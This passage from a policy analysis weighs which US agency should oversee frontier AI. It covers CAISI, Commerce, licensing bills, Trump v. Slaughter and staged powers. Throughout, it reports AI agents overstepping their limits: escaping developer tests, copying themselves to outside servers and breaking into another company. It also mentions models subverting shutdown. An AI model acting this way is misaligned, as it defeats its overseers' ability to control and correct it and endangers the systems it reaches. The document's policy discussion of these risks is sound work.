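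Congress later gave CISA more powers. In 2021 it let the agency subpoena internet companies to identify the owners of vulnerable systems, and in 2022 it passed the law on reporting cyber incidents. This gradual approach kept each step small enough to pass, but it took about 20 years, and CISA still cannot order a private company to shut down a system.

Representative Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, would likewise write an existing office, CAISI, into law. But the directorate that became CISA already had thousands of employees and years of experience responding to attacks. A statute would make CAISI harder to abolish but would not give it a comparable workforce.

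### Two technologies without a new regulator

Congress has also left new technologies to existing agencies. In 1974 a group of scientists called for a pause in some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might escape from a laboratory and spread disease. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much of the country's medical research, issued safety guidelines for the experiments.

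The guidelines bound only institutions that took NIH money, and the main penalty for breaking them was losing that money. Companies followed the guidelines voluntarily. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978, including one to create a national commission, but none passed. The feared accidents did not happen, and NIH gradually relaxed the guidelines as researchers learned more about the risks.

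This is the most encouraging precedent for people who oppose a new AI agency, because scientists warned of the risk early and an existing body wrote flexible rules. It worked partly because universities needed federal grants, which the government could withhold. Leading AI developers raise their money from investors and customers, so the government could not rely on that penalty. The scientists of the 1970s were also worried about something that had not occurred, whereas OpenAI's agents have already escaped from a test and attacked another company.

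For commercial human spaceflight, Congress used an existing agency but limited its powers. A 2004 law lets the FAA license private launches to protect people on the ground. It generally bars the agency from setting rules to protect the people on board unless a design or practice has caused a death, a serious injury or a dangerous close call. Companies must instead tell passengers about the risks and get their written consent. Supporters of this limit argued that early safety rules could lock a young industry into poor designs.

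Congress meant the limit to last eight years but has repeatedly extended it, including in 2015, a year after a co-pilot died on a test flight of Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo. A 2024 law moved the end date to January 2028. Waiting to regulate is easier to justify when the risk falls on space tourists, who choose to take it, than when an escaped AI system could enter a hospital's network.

### Why these cases cannot prove a rule

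All six agencies come from laws that Congress passed, so they are little help in estimating how often it tries to pass one and fails. Choosing different cases could also change the pattern. In 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people, Congress required drug companies to show that new medicines were safe. Adding that case would make disasters look more important in prompting Congress to act.

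The delay also depends on which event starts the count. Creating the Federal Aviation Agency took two years counting from the Grand Canyon collision, but only 15 months counting from Curtis's report. Many other things differed between 1946 and 2018, including the strength of the industries involved and how well the parties worked together. With so few cases, nobody can separate the effects of these differences from the effect of a disaster.

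The Environmental Protection Agency is missing from the table because President Nixon assembled it in 1970 under a law that let presidents reorganize agencies unless Congress objected. That authority lapsed in 1984, so President Trump would need a new law to create an AI regulator.

### Altman's licensing agency

The best-known proposal for a new AI agency came from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which the agency would regulate. On 16 May 2023, he told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability and take licenses away from developers that broke its safety standards. According to the transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, he also wanted independent audits and specific tests that a model would have to pass before deployment. His example was a test of whether a model could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild"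 (exfiltrating means escaping from the developer's systems).

Several senators from both parties supported a federal AI agency at the hearing, according to the law firm Pillsbury. One of them, Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared the idea to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, since nobody can simply decide to build a nuclear power plant. Gary Marcus, a professor and AI researcher, proposed a safety review like the FDA's before companies released a model widely, and an agency that would monitor models after release and could recall them.

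IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, disagreed. She wanted rules for the use of AI in particular areas, such as elections, and argued that existing regulators could act without waiting for a new agency. Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, replied that those regulators lacked the money and many of the legal powers they needed, and Montgomery agreed.

Rules for particular uses would work poorly for the self-copying model. Its developer was using it to write software, a low-risk use, and the danger came from what the model did without instructions. The license Altman proposed could have covered the developer during training, long before any release. But his tests would have applied only before a model went "into the world", so a developer could have used a model internally without passing them.

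OpenAI has since moved away from this proposal, and its June 2026 blueprint would not even let CAISI block a release.

### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

In September 2023 Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed a licensing system run by an "independent oversight body". According to AGORA's unofficial copy of the text, *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), the system would cover companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To keep a license, a company would have to manage its risks, test models before deployment, control how it used data and report harmful incidents.

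The body could audit companies that applied for licenses and might share enforcement with state attorneys general. It would keep a public database that included serious incidents. Its staff would be subject to strict conflict-of-interest rules, because the senators worried that the industry would capture its regulator or hire away its officials.

The framework would give an agency a clear basis for refusing to let a company operate, which none of the later bills does in the same way. But it is a short outline that does not mention loss of control, set a budget, or specify who would run the agency or what would happen in an emergency. The agency would also have to study AI's effects on jobs and oversee facial recognition, so its few experts on frontier models might have to compete with many other teams for money.

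Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of that year. Two years later, the senators behind the framework introduced S. 2938, which would postpone choosing a permanent regulator. CSET, a Georgetown University research center on technology and security, had pointed out that Congress would have to define some key terms before AI developers could be licensed.

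A new agency could have one mission and no duty to promote the industry. Congress could also design its hiring rules and emergency powers for AI from the start. These are advantages over Commerce and Energy, but a new agency would take a long time to set up unless it took over CAISI and borrowed secure facilities from the national laboratories. The White House opposes a new AI regulator, so Congress might also have to override a veto to create one.

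### What *Trump v. Slaughter* means for an independent agency

Congress has traditionally made a regulator independent by putting several commissioners in charge, giving them fixed terms, and letting the president remove them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. This is meant to let commissioners make unpopular decisions without losing their jobs. For example, they might have to stop an AI model from a company whose leaders are close to the president.

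In March 2025 President Trump fired the two remaining Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He said that keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct. Slaughter sued. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her six to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, the 1935 decision that had upheld the commissioners' protection from being fired without cause.

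Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to remove anyone who uses it on his behalf. The FTC uses executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues in federal court. An AI agency that licensed developers or ordered them to stop a model would do much the same. Replacing the commissioners with a single director would not make protection from removal constitutional, because the Court rejected similar protection for the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2020.

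In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, however, the Court upheld removal protections for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the institution's "distinct historical tradition", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). A new AI agency would not have such a tradition.

The ruling formally covers only the FTC, but dozens of other agencies have similar protections, including the product safety commission and the NRC. Trump had already fired members of both. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) notes that Congress created many agencies assuming they would have some independence from the White House.

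Congress could still write removal protection into an AI law, but doing so would probably achieve little. In past cases, the Supreme Court has struck down the protection and left the rest of the agency in place. If it did the same here, the agency would keep all its powers over AI companies, and the president would control how it used them.

Whether this is good for AI safety depends partly on the president. Roberts argued that when one elected person controls officials, voters know whom to blame if those officials use power badly. That would be useful for loss of control, because responsibility for it is now split among many agencies. But a president could also fire commissioners for acting against a company he favored, or press them to punish one he disliked. In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued that the ruling upset more than a century of law and practice and would cause "chaos"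 for courts and agencies.

Congress might still be able to protect a body that investigates but cannot punish anyone. The majority said that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work, and it distinguished gathering information from enforcing the law. An AI investigation board could perhaps examine incidents and publish its findings, while Commerce or another department issued orders. The Court did not decide how much power such a body could have, and letting a board demand a developer's model weights might make it look more like an enforcer.

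The Congressional Research Service suggests other limits on presidential control. Congress could require a minimum number of commissioners to be present before an agency acts, or a supermajority for important decisions. If a commission had three members from the president's party and two from the other, a four-vote rule would require the majority to persuade at least one member of the other party. But a president who can fire those two members can leave their seats empty, and then the commission could not act.

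That would be dangerous if a model were copying itself overnight. Congress could reduce the risk by letting the chair issue a temporary emergency order alone, as the NRC's chairman can, and requiring a wider vote to extend it. It could also require the agency to publish its test results and explain in writing any decision not to act on a warning. A president could still replace the officials who made those decisions, but the public would have a record of what those officials had known.

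## Should one agency lead, or should several share the work?

A new AI agency would still need the Energy Department's laboratories, the NSA's hacking experts and CISA's contacts with infrastructure companies. So would any existing department that took the job. Congress therefore has to decide how these agencies would work together, and it could use one of three models:

- **Single regulator:** One agency tests models, writes the rules, receives incident reports and issues orders.
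- **Lead agency:** One agency directs the others on this risk and answers for the result, but the others do part of the work.
- **Coordinated agencies:** Each agency keeps its own duties and powers, and a council or the White House tries to settle disagreements.

Federal work on AI is closest to the coordinated model today, with the Super Intelligence Force as the council.

### The 2024 Senate framework

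In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King asked Senate leaders to consider licensing the most capable models. Their framework (Office of Senator Reed, 2024) would have required developers to notify an oversight body before training such a model and to get a license before releasing it. The license could limit who used the model, for example by letting anyone download a low-risk model but only vetted customers use a riskier one.

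The senators offered four options for the oversight body. The first was a new interagency body, modeled on the committee that reviews foreign investment, which could draw on specialists in each kind of danger and keep their agencies in contact. The second was the Commerce Department, which already had NIST and the Bureau of Industry and Security. The third was the Energy Department, which had supercomputers, the national laboratories and long experience handling secrets. The fourth was a new agency, because they argued that frontier models pose risks that "do not fit neatly within existing agency jurisdictions".

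Under every option, the body would hire AI scientists and could borrow weapons and cybersecurity experts from other agencies, so even a new agency might depend on others for some of its staff.

The framework from Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King covered only biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. MIRI's *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) urged them to add the difficulty of controlling autonomous systems, which could cause a catastrophe even when their users meant well. This omission affects the choice of agency. The government has had nuclear weapons experts for 80 years, so it makes sense to send nuclear tests to them. No department has comparable experience with models that evade control, so there is less expertise to draw on.

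In December 2024, the four senators and Maggie Hassan chose the Commerce Department when they turned the framework into a bill, S. 5616, according to the Office of Senator Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*.

### How agencies have shared other risks

#### Biotechnology

In 1986 the Reagan White House decided that existing laws were enough to regulate biotechnology. Its Coordinated Framework divided products among agencies, mainly by use. The FDA took food and drugs, the Environmental Protection Agency took pesticides, and the Agriculture Department took plants that might act as pests. Companies could sell genetically engineered crops without waiting for a new law, and by the mid-2010s these varieties covered about 90% or more of American corn, cotton and soybean acreage.

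The division worked badly when a product moved from one agency's area of responsibility into another's. In 1998 the EPA approved StarLink, a genetically engineered corn, only for animal feed and industrial use, because it could not rule out allergic reactions in people. StarLink got mixed with other corn. No agency had been routinely testing food for it, and in 2000 a coalition of environmental groups found it in taco shells. Food companies recalled hundreds of products, though health officials found no proof that StarLink had harmed anyone.

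The framework also left gaps. In 2011 the Agriculture Department concluded that its rules did not cover an engineered bluegrass that could survive weedkiller, because the developer had not used genetic material from a plant pest. The grass could spread by itself, but the department's authority depended on how the developer had made it. A self-copying AI system could fall into a similar gap if every agency could act only when a case involved a weapon, a crime or a foreign owner.

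#### Foreign investment

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which examines foreign purchases of American companies for national security risks, resembles the lead-agency model. The Treasury chairs the committee and can name another department to help lead a case, and members such as Defense, Energy and Homeland Security contribute specialists. CFIUS can demand safeguards as a condition of a deal, and the president can block the deal.

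CFIUS therefore lets several departments combine classified evidence and reach a binding decision. It failed politically in 2006, when it approved a Dubai state-owned company's takeover of operations at several American ports. President George W. Bush learned of the approval only afterwards. Congress was furious, the company agreed to sell the operations, and a 2007 law required more senior officials to vouch for the committee's decisions.

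The committee can also fail to agree. In December 2024 its members could not reach a consensus on Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel and left the decision to President Biden, who blocked it. President Trump later allowed the deal with conditions. A CFIUS case can take 90 days before it reaches the president, which is tolerable for a company purchase but too slow for an AI attack that might be over in hours.

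#### Financial stability

Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council in 2010 because no regulator had been responsible for dangers that spread between banks, insurers and markets. The Treasury secretary chairs it, and the heads of the main financial regulators vote. The council can place a large company that is not a bank under Federal Reserve supervision.

The council has used this power on four companies. GE Capital sold most of its business and left the list in 2016, which was arguably a success because the company had become less dangerous. MetLife persuaded a judge to cancel its designation the same year. The council released AIG and Prudential during the first Trump administration, leaving no companies on the list.

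The council has also pressed its members to act. In 2012 it proposed stricter rules for money market funds after the SEC's chair failed to win enough votes for her plan. The SEC adopted new rules in 2014. But the council could not write those rules itself, and the Federal Reserve had to support the funds again in March 2020.

Barnabi reports in *Sen. Warner leads introduction of legislation* that Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed that this council coordinate the response to AI threats to financial markets, such as deepfakes. A council suits that job because each regulator on it already has power over banks, brokers or exchanges. It would be much less useful for loss of control, because a council only combines its members' existing powers and so can't stop a developer's model if none of its members can.

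### Accountability, speed and expertise

A single regulator gives companies one agency to contact and Congress one agency to hold accountable. In August 2026, Warner and four other Democratic senators raised concerns about the administration's unpredictable handling of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI and its opaque standards for judging a model's risk to national security (Office of Senator Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

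A single regulator could also act before anyone knew the cause of an incident. In the first hours after a model used stolen passwords, investigators might suspect a criminal, a foreign government or the model itself. If a different agency handled each possibility, officials would not know who was in charge until they had finished much of the investigation.

AI companies have their own reasons to want one agency in control. Anthropic's draft bill would have Commerce go to a judge to suspend a model and would bar every other federal agency from suspending one, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, and four months later the export controls took its best models offline for nearly three weeks.

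But if a single regulator's director misread the evidence or wanted to protect a company, no other official could step in. Supporters of a single regulator can reply that Congress could name a backup who may act only when the regulator misses a deadline. The regulator would still be accountable for the result and the delay.

The main argument for sharing the work is that the Energy Department, the NSA and CISA already have relevant expertise. Moving their specialists into one agency would take years and could weaken the agencies' current work. Separate agencies might also notice different warning signs in the same model.

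When several agencies share the work, each may assume another is handling the problem, as the StarLink case suggests. Congress could define each agency's duties in advance, which would help with foreseeable tasks. But someone would still have to settle disputes during an emergency, and White House officials might be busy with another crisis.

A lead agency offers most of the benefits of both approaches. It can use other departments' experts, but those departments cannot delay its decision by disagreeing. Avoiding delay matters more for loss of control than for foreign investment because a model can keep copying itself while officials argue.

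### The Warner, Schatz and Kim bill

Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 with two other Democrats, Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. The bill would set up an AI safety board under the Commerce Department (Grube, 2026, *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*). Developers would have to share new models with the federal government before releasing them publicly.

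Putting the board inside Commerce would make one department clearly responsible for it, whereas no single department would be responsible for a council of equals. But the duty to share models depends on public release, so, like S. 5616, it doesn't cover models that are only used internally.

An earlier Warner bill, the Secure A.I. Development Act (S. 5061), divides the work more explicitly. Warner introduced it on 21 July, the day OpenAI announced its role in the breach. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, the bill would place an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board at NIST and a testing facility at the NSA. Developers would have to register their frontier models and give the NSA the weights at least 21 days before putting a model on the market. A company that failed to comply would be fined at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available.

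The NSA is a sensible choice for examining model weights because it already protects valuable secrets. But it belongs to the Defense Department, while the risk board would be part of Commerce. An NSA tester who saw a model trying to escape would have to alert the board across departments, and the warning might include classified details that some of the board's staff could not read.

The three senators tried to force a vote on their newer bill around the start of October, Grube reported, but it had not become law by early December. The Senate can pass a bill quickly if no senator objects. In September, Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected to Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act and blocked it, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Kennedy's bill would require developers to build a kill switch but let them,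 rather than a federal agency, decide when to use it.

### One way to divide the work

Suppose Congress made Commerce the lead agency, as several of the main bills would. It could divide the work like this:

| Task | Who decides | Who helps |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | CAISI combines all the results into one judgment | NSA tests hacking; Energy tests weapons risks and provides isolated computers |
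| Rulemaking | Commerce secretary | CISA, NSA and Energy have 30 days to comment but no veto |
| Incident response | CISA runs a round-the-clock desk and warns victims | CAISI advises on the model; FBI investigates possible crimes |
| Shutdown orders | Commerce secretary, for up to three days without a judge's approval | Homeland security secretary can issue a 24-hour order if Commerce has not decided within six hours |

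If a cloud company found copies of an unfamiliar model at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, it would call CISA's desk. CISA would alert the other cloud companies, and CAISI's specialist on call would contact the developer. The commerce secretary would have until 8 a.m. either to order the developer to stop the original model or to explain in writing why not. The FBI could investigate in the meantime, but nobody would have to wait for it to identify a culprit.

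The arrangement would have its own weak points. Commerce could not stop the NSA from moving its testers to a more urgent foreign threat, so Congress would need to pay for a fixed number of AI posts at the NSA. The homeland security secretary might use the backup power on weak evidence. Limiting the secretary to one 24-hour order per incident would reduce the damage from a mistake.

### How committees shape the choice of agency

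This arrangement would also be hard to pass because different committees oversee the agencies involved. The House and the Senate refer bills to committees mainly by subject, and the House can refer parts of one bill to several committees. Saxena reported that the Great American AI Act draft might have gone to as many as eight House committees as a single bill. The draft was split into 11 bills, and each was sent to the committee responsible for its subject. In September, Representative Obernolte still hoped to recombine them for a vote in December.

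The bills that matter most for loss of control went to only a few committees.

| Bill | Agency with the main role | Committee |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce | House Energy and Commerce |
| H.R. 9363 | CAISI | House Science |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | FTC | House Energy and Commerce |
| S. 5616 (2024) | Commerce | Senate Commerce |
| S. 5061 | NIST and NSA | Senate Commerce |
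| S. 2938 | Energy | Senate Commerce |

The split between House committees may help explain why the FRONTIER Act leaves out CAISI. The Science Committee, which oversees research agencies, handled the bill to make CAISI permanent, while Energy and Commerce received the bill with enforcement powers. As a result, the government's most experienced AI testers and its proposed regulator ended up in separate bills.

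S. 2938 shows that a bill's subject can matter more than the agency involved in deciding which Senate committee receives it. The Energy Department would run the bill's testing program, but the bill went to the Commerce Committee, which has less reason to strengthen a department that other committees mostly oversee. Reuters reported that the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, took part in the September talks on giving the commerce secretary new powers over AI. On 10 September it seemed that senators might introduce a bill within a week (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*), but the talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

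Committee leaders can promote some bills and ignore others, though they may not get the agency they prefer. Senator Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, wants NIST's standards to cover loss of human control and agents that escape test environments, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, is poised to lead the House Science Committee and has named AI as a priority, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*. Both have reason to keep much of the work in the Commerce Department.

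Divisions between congressional committees can be hard to change. The SEC and the agency that regulates futures markets do similar work, but they remain separate partly because the agriculture committees oversee futures. Merging agencies does not necessarily merge their oversight. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission found that Homeland Security's leaders answered to 88 committees and subcommittees.

#### The dispute over a select committee

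Congress could create a committee specifically for AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become House speaker in January, declined in October to rule one out. In November, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against such a committee to protect their own jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report cited by Lau and colleagues. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee on AI but lost the Democratic leadership election on 1 December to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position.

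The incoming leaders have a practical reason to object, besides protecting their influence. Their committees have staff who understand the agencies, and a new panel would need time to learn. Congress has also had mixed results with special committees. From 1946 to 1977, a joint committee handled nearly all atomic energy legislation. This gave the Atomic Energy Commission a clear overseer, but critics thought the committee had become too favorable to the industry.

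A temporary committee worked faster in 2002. The House had a nine-member select committee assemble the Homeland Security bill from the recommendations of a dozen existing committees, and passed the bill about five weeks later. But House select committees often lack the power to send a bill to the floor. If Jeffries created an AI panel without that power, the existing committees would still decide which agency would be responsible.

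## Should Congress name a regulator before serious harm has occurred?

Every proposal to put an agency in charge assumes that Congress should act before an AI system causes a disaster. Congress has good reason to name an agency now to test models and collect incident reports, because this work costs little and takes years to do well. Letting an agency decide which models companies may release is harder to justify, since nobody can yet test reliably for loss of control. The November 2026 elections made legislation more likely, but President Trump can still veto it.

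The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work, but one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

### The case for acting now

Waiting is most dangerous when nobody can undo the harm. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can order a recall if a toy turns out to be flammable. But if a model has copied itself to computers around the world, a new law could punish its developer but might not make it possible to recover every copy.

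An agency also needs time to become useful. The Consumer Product Safety Commission issued its first standard about four years after Congress passed its founding act. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing advanced AI, argues that governments should build regulatory capacity before they know how large the risks are, because there may be too little time to build it afterwards.

Amodei (2026) explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic used to prefer laws that only made companies disclose their safety practices, because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, and detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. By June 2026 he thought the evidence was clear enough for the government to require tests of frontier models and block unsafe ones, much as the FAA does with aircraft. He pointed to the hacking ability of Anthropic's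 Mythos Preview model and warned that serious risks from autonomous AI "may not be far behind", a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Supporters of a regulator see the 2026 incidents as warnings. Opponents can reply that nobody was hurt, that Hugging Face stopped the intruders itself and that OpenAI shut its agents down. The incidents show that agents can escape a developer's tests, but not how likely a catastrophe is.

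### The case for waiting

President Trump wrote on Truth Social that it is a hoax that AI will "take over, consume, and destroy the World", and that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. But three of his own agencies, NIST, the NSA and CISA, advised developers in October to prepare for agents that escape their operators' control.

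Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more careful case against drastic measures in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread through society gradually, as electricity did, giving people time to adapt. If they are right, measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse. They prefer policies that reduce uncertainty about the risks and make society more resilient.

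Resilience means having many defenses, so that one failure does not cause a disaster. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with nonproliferation, which tries to limit who can obtain dangerous AI. They call nonproliferation "brittle" because it relies on a single chokepoint. For example, controls on a developer offer little protection once someone steals its model's weights. By contrast, a water company that replaces its default passwords is safer from both criminals and runaway agents.

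This is a good reason not to rely on a regulator alone. But Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience, partly because it is easier to justify intervening in AI companies than in society at large. Stronger passwords would also not give anyone the power to make a developer stop running a dangerous model.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that there are strict limits on how fast it can improve. Much of the argument over when to name a regulator depends on this disagreement. Officials can learn from small incidents before a large one if AI improves gradually, but if AI systems greatly speed up their own development, the first incident that convinces everyone of the danger might be too serious to contain.

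A regulator might also end up serving the companies it oversees, a problem known as regulatory capture. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees this danger in the draft Great American AI Act's plan to license private auditors. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, who want much tougher rules, have a similar worry. According to Common Dreams, they argue that nobody can reliably judge a model's future dangers, so companies could "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

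Strict rules could also drive AI development abroad. This is a serious objection to a long American ban, which would not bind Chinese developers. It is a weaker objection to mandatory testing, because a company that moved overseas would still want American customers, and Congress could require the same tests for any model sold to them.

### What would an agency have to achieve to pay for itself?

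Suppose Congress gave an agency $100 million a year, as the draft Great American AI Act would give CAISI. The agency would pay for itself if it reduced the expected yearly loss by at least that amount. The expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, so the agency would have to reduce the yearly probability by at least its budget divided by the size of the loss.

| Size of the loss | Reduction in yearly probability that would cover $100 million |
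|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10 percentage points |
| $10 billion | 1 percentage point |
| $100 billion | 0.1 percentage points |
| $1 trillion | 0.01 percentage points |

To justify its budget, the agency would have to cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion loss from, say, 15% to 5%, which is a lot to expect from a small office. For a $1 trillion loss, a cut from 0.05% to 0.04% would be enough.

But an agency can lower the yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss by 0.01 percentage points only if that chance is at least 0.01% to begin with. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the real probability.

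The agency might also fail to reduce the risk. If it had only a one-in-four chance of succeeding, the reduction when it succeeded would have to be four times as large, or 0.04 percentage points for a $1 trillion loss. The agency could even increase the risk by giving people false confidence in a model it had tested.

The most important omission is the harm that delay could cause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable just a few years later. He still wants to slow AI development so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. But if AI speeds up medical research, a slow review could mean that more patients die before a cure arrives, as his father did.

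If an agency's reviews delayed benefits worth $5 billion a year, its total cost would be $5.1 billion, and to break even it would have to cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss by 0.51 percentage points instead of 0.01. The $5 billion is only an illustration, but it shows why an agency's powers matter more than its budget. Collecting incident reports delays almost nothing, while holding back every frontier model for three months could be very expensive.

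The calculation also leaves out harms that money cannot measure or repair. If people permanently lost control of a powerful AI system, they might have no later chance to correct the mistake.

### Adding powers in stages

Congress could name an agency now but limit its duties to testing models and receiving incident reports. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) recommends a similar middle course between imposing detailed rules on companies' risk management and waiting for better methods. Governments could encourage companies to develop their methods quickly and keep revising them. An agency could check how often each company updated its safety plan and whether it had resolved the questions the plan had left open.

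This would produce some of the evidence that both sides lack. But if a report showed that a model was escaping, the agency could only advise the developer to stop it.

Congress could therefore write stronger powers into the law that begin when models reach a stated level of capability. Some AI companies already have policies like this. *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) describes them as conditional red lines, which require a company to strengthen its safeguards if a model gains a certain dangerous ability. Under such a law, an agency might gain the power to block releases once any model had copied itself to outside servers in a test.

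Companies and officials could easily disagree about whether a model had reached the threshold, as METR's widely varying estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest. Khan objects that OpenAI's blueprint specifies its limits on state laws in far more detail than its thresholds or measurement methods. To prevent prolonged disputes, Congress could have the stronger powers take effect on a fixed date unless the agency certified that no model had reached the threshold.

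Emergency orders should not depend on a capability threshold, because officials would need them most when a model turned out to be more capable than its tests had suggested.

Congress could also make powers expire unless it renewed them, which would limit the damage from a badly designed rule. Most major provisions of the Great American AI Act draft would end after three years, including CAISI's legal basis. Cato considers this perhaps the greatest concern about the draft, because Congress would build a complex system and then let its survival depend on changing politics. Experts might also hesitate to join an office that could soon close. Congress could instead make the office permanent and let only its strongest powers expire.

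### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar want much stronger measures immediately. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, unveiled on 23 September 2026, would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence sets safety rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

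In their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar say the department would monitor frontier systems at every stage, which would presumably include internal use. It would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as "subverting shutdown commands", and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

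OpenAI's blueprint would let developers keep releasing models without mandatory tests until CAISI was ready, but this bill's pause would make them wait for the new department. That would give companies a reason to want a well-staffed regulator quickly, though a president could prolong the pause by failing to appoint the department's leaders.

The ban might also cover products that millions of people use, because today's leading models arguably already meet the summary's definition of superintelligence. That definition includes systems that "match or exceed" people "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The sponsors' press release, in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers more narrowly to AI that exceeds people across most domains.

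The bill would also ban any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Officials could not let a model attempt this, so they would have to judge its ability with the same uncertain tests they would need under a less drastic law.

Some AI company employees support the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and "we shouldn't be playing such games". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The bill would make it US policy to try to prevent that through international agreements and export controls, but the American pause would not depend on other countries agreeing.

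Amodei would slow development instead. Under his plan, the government could block unsafe models, and companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told TechCrunch this was "too fast", Common Dreams reported. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. The one federal bill the company has promoted would let the government stop a model only if a catastrophe were imminent.

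### After the November elections

Democrats will control both chambers from January, but they cannot pass an AI law alone. They will need at least four Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so they would need at least 11 Republican senators and dozens of Republican representatives. Days after the election, Trump wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*.

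Democrats will probably start with investigations, because Trump cannot veto them. In October, Representative Lofgren and other Democratic committee leaders asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to report unintended actions by their AI tools, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). They want each action reported within 48 hours of its detection, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*.

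Democrats also disagree about what to pass. Senator Schumer's stated priorities include protecting consumers from the energy costs of data centers. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wants a pause on advanced AI on the first day of the new Congress. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan, wants an independent agency with enforcement powers like the FDA's. Another proposal would require AI companies to hold a federal charter, as many banks do.

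Voters are more united. In an October survey cited by the National Law Review, 66% of registered voters wanted more AI regulation. Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, cites polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, wanted the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slowed development.

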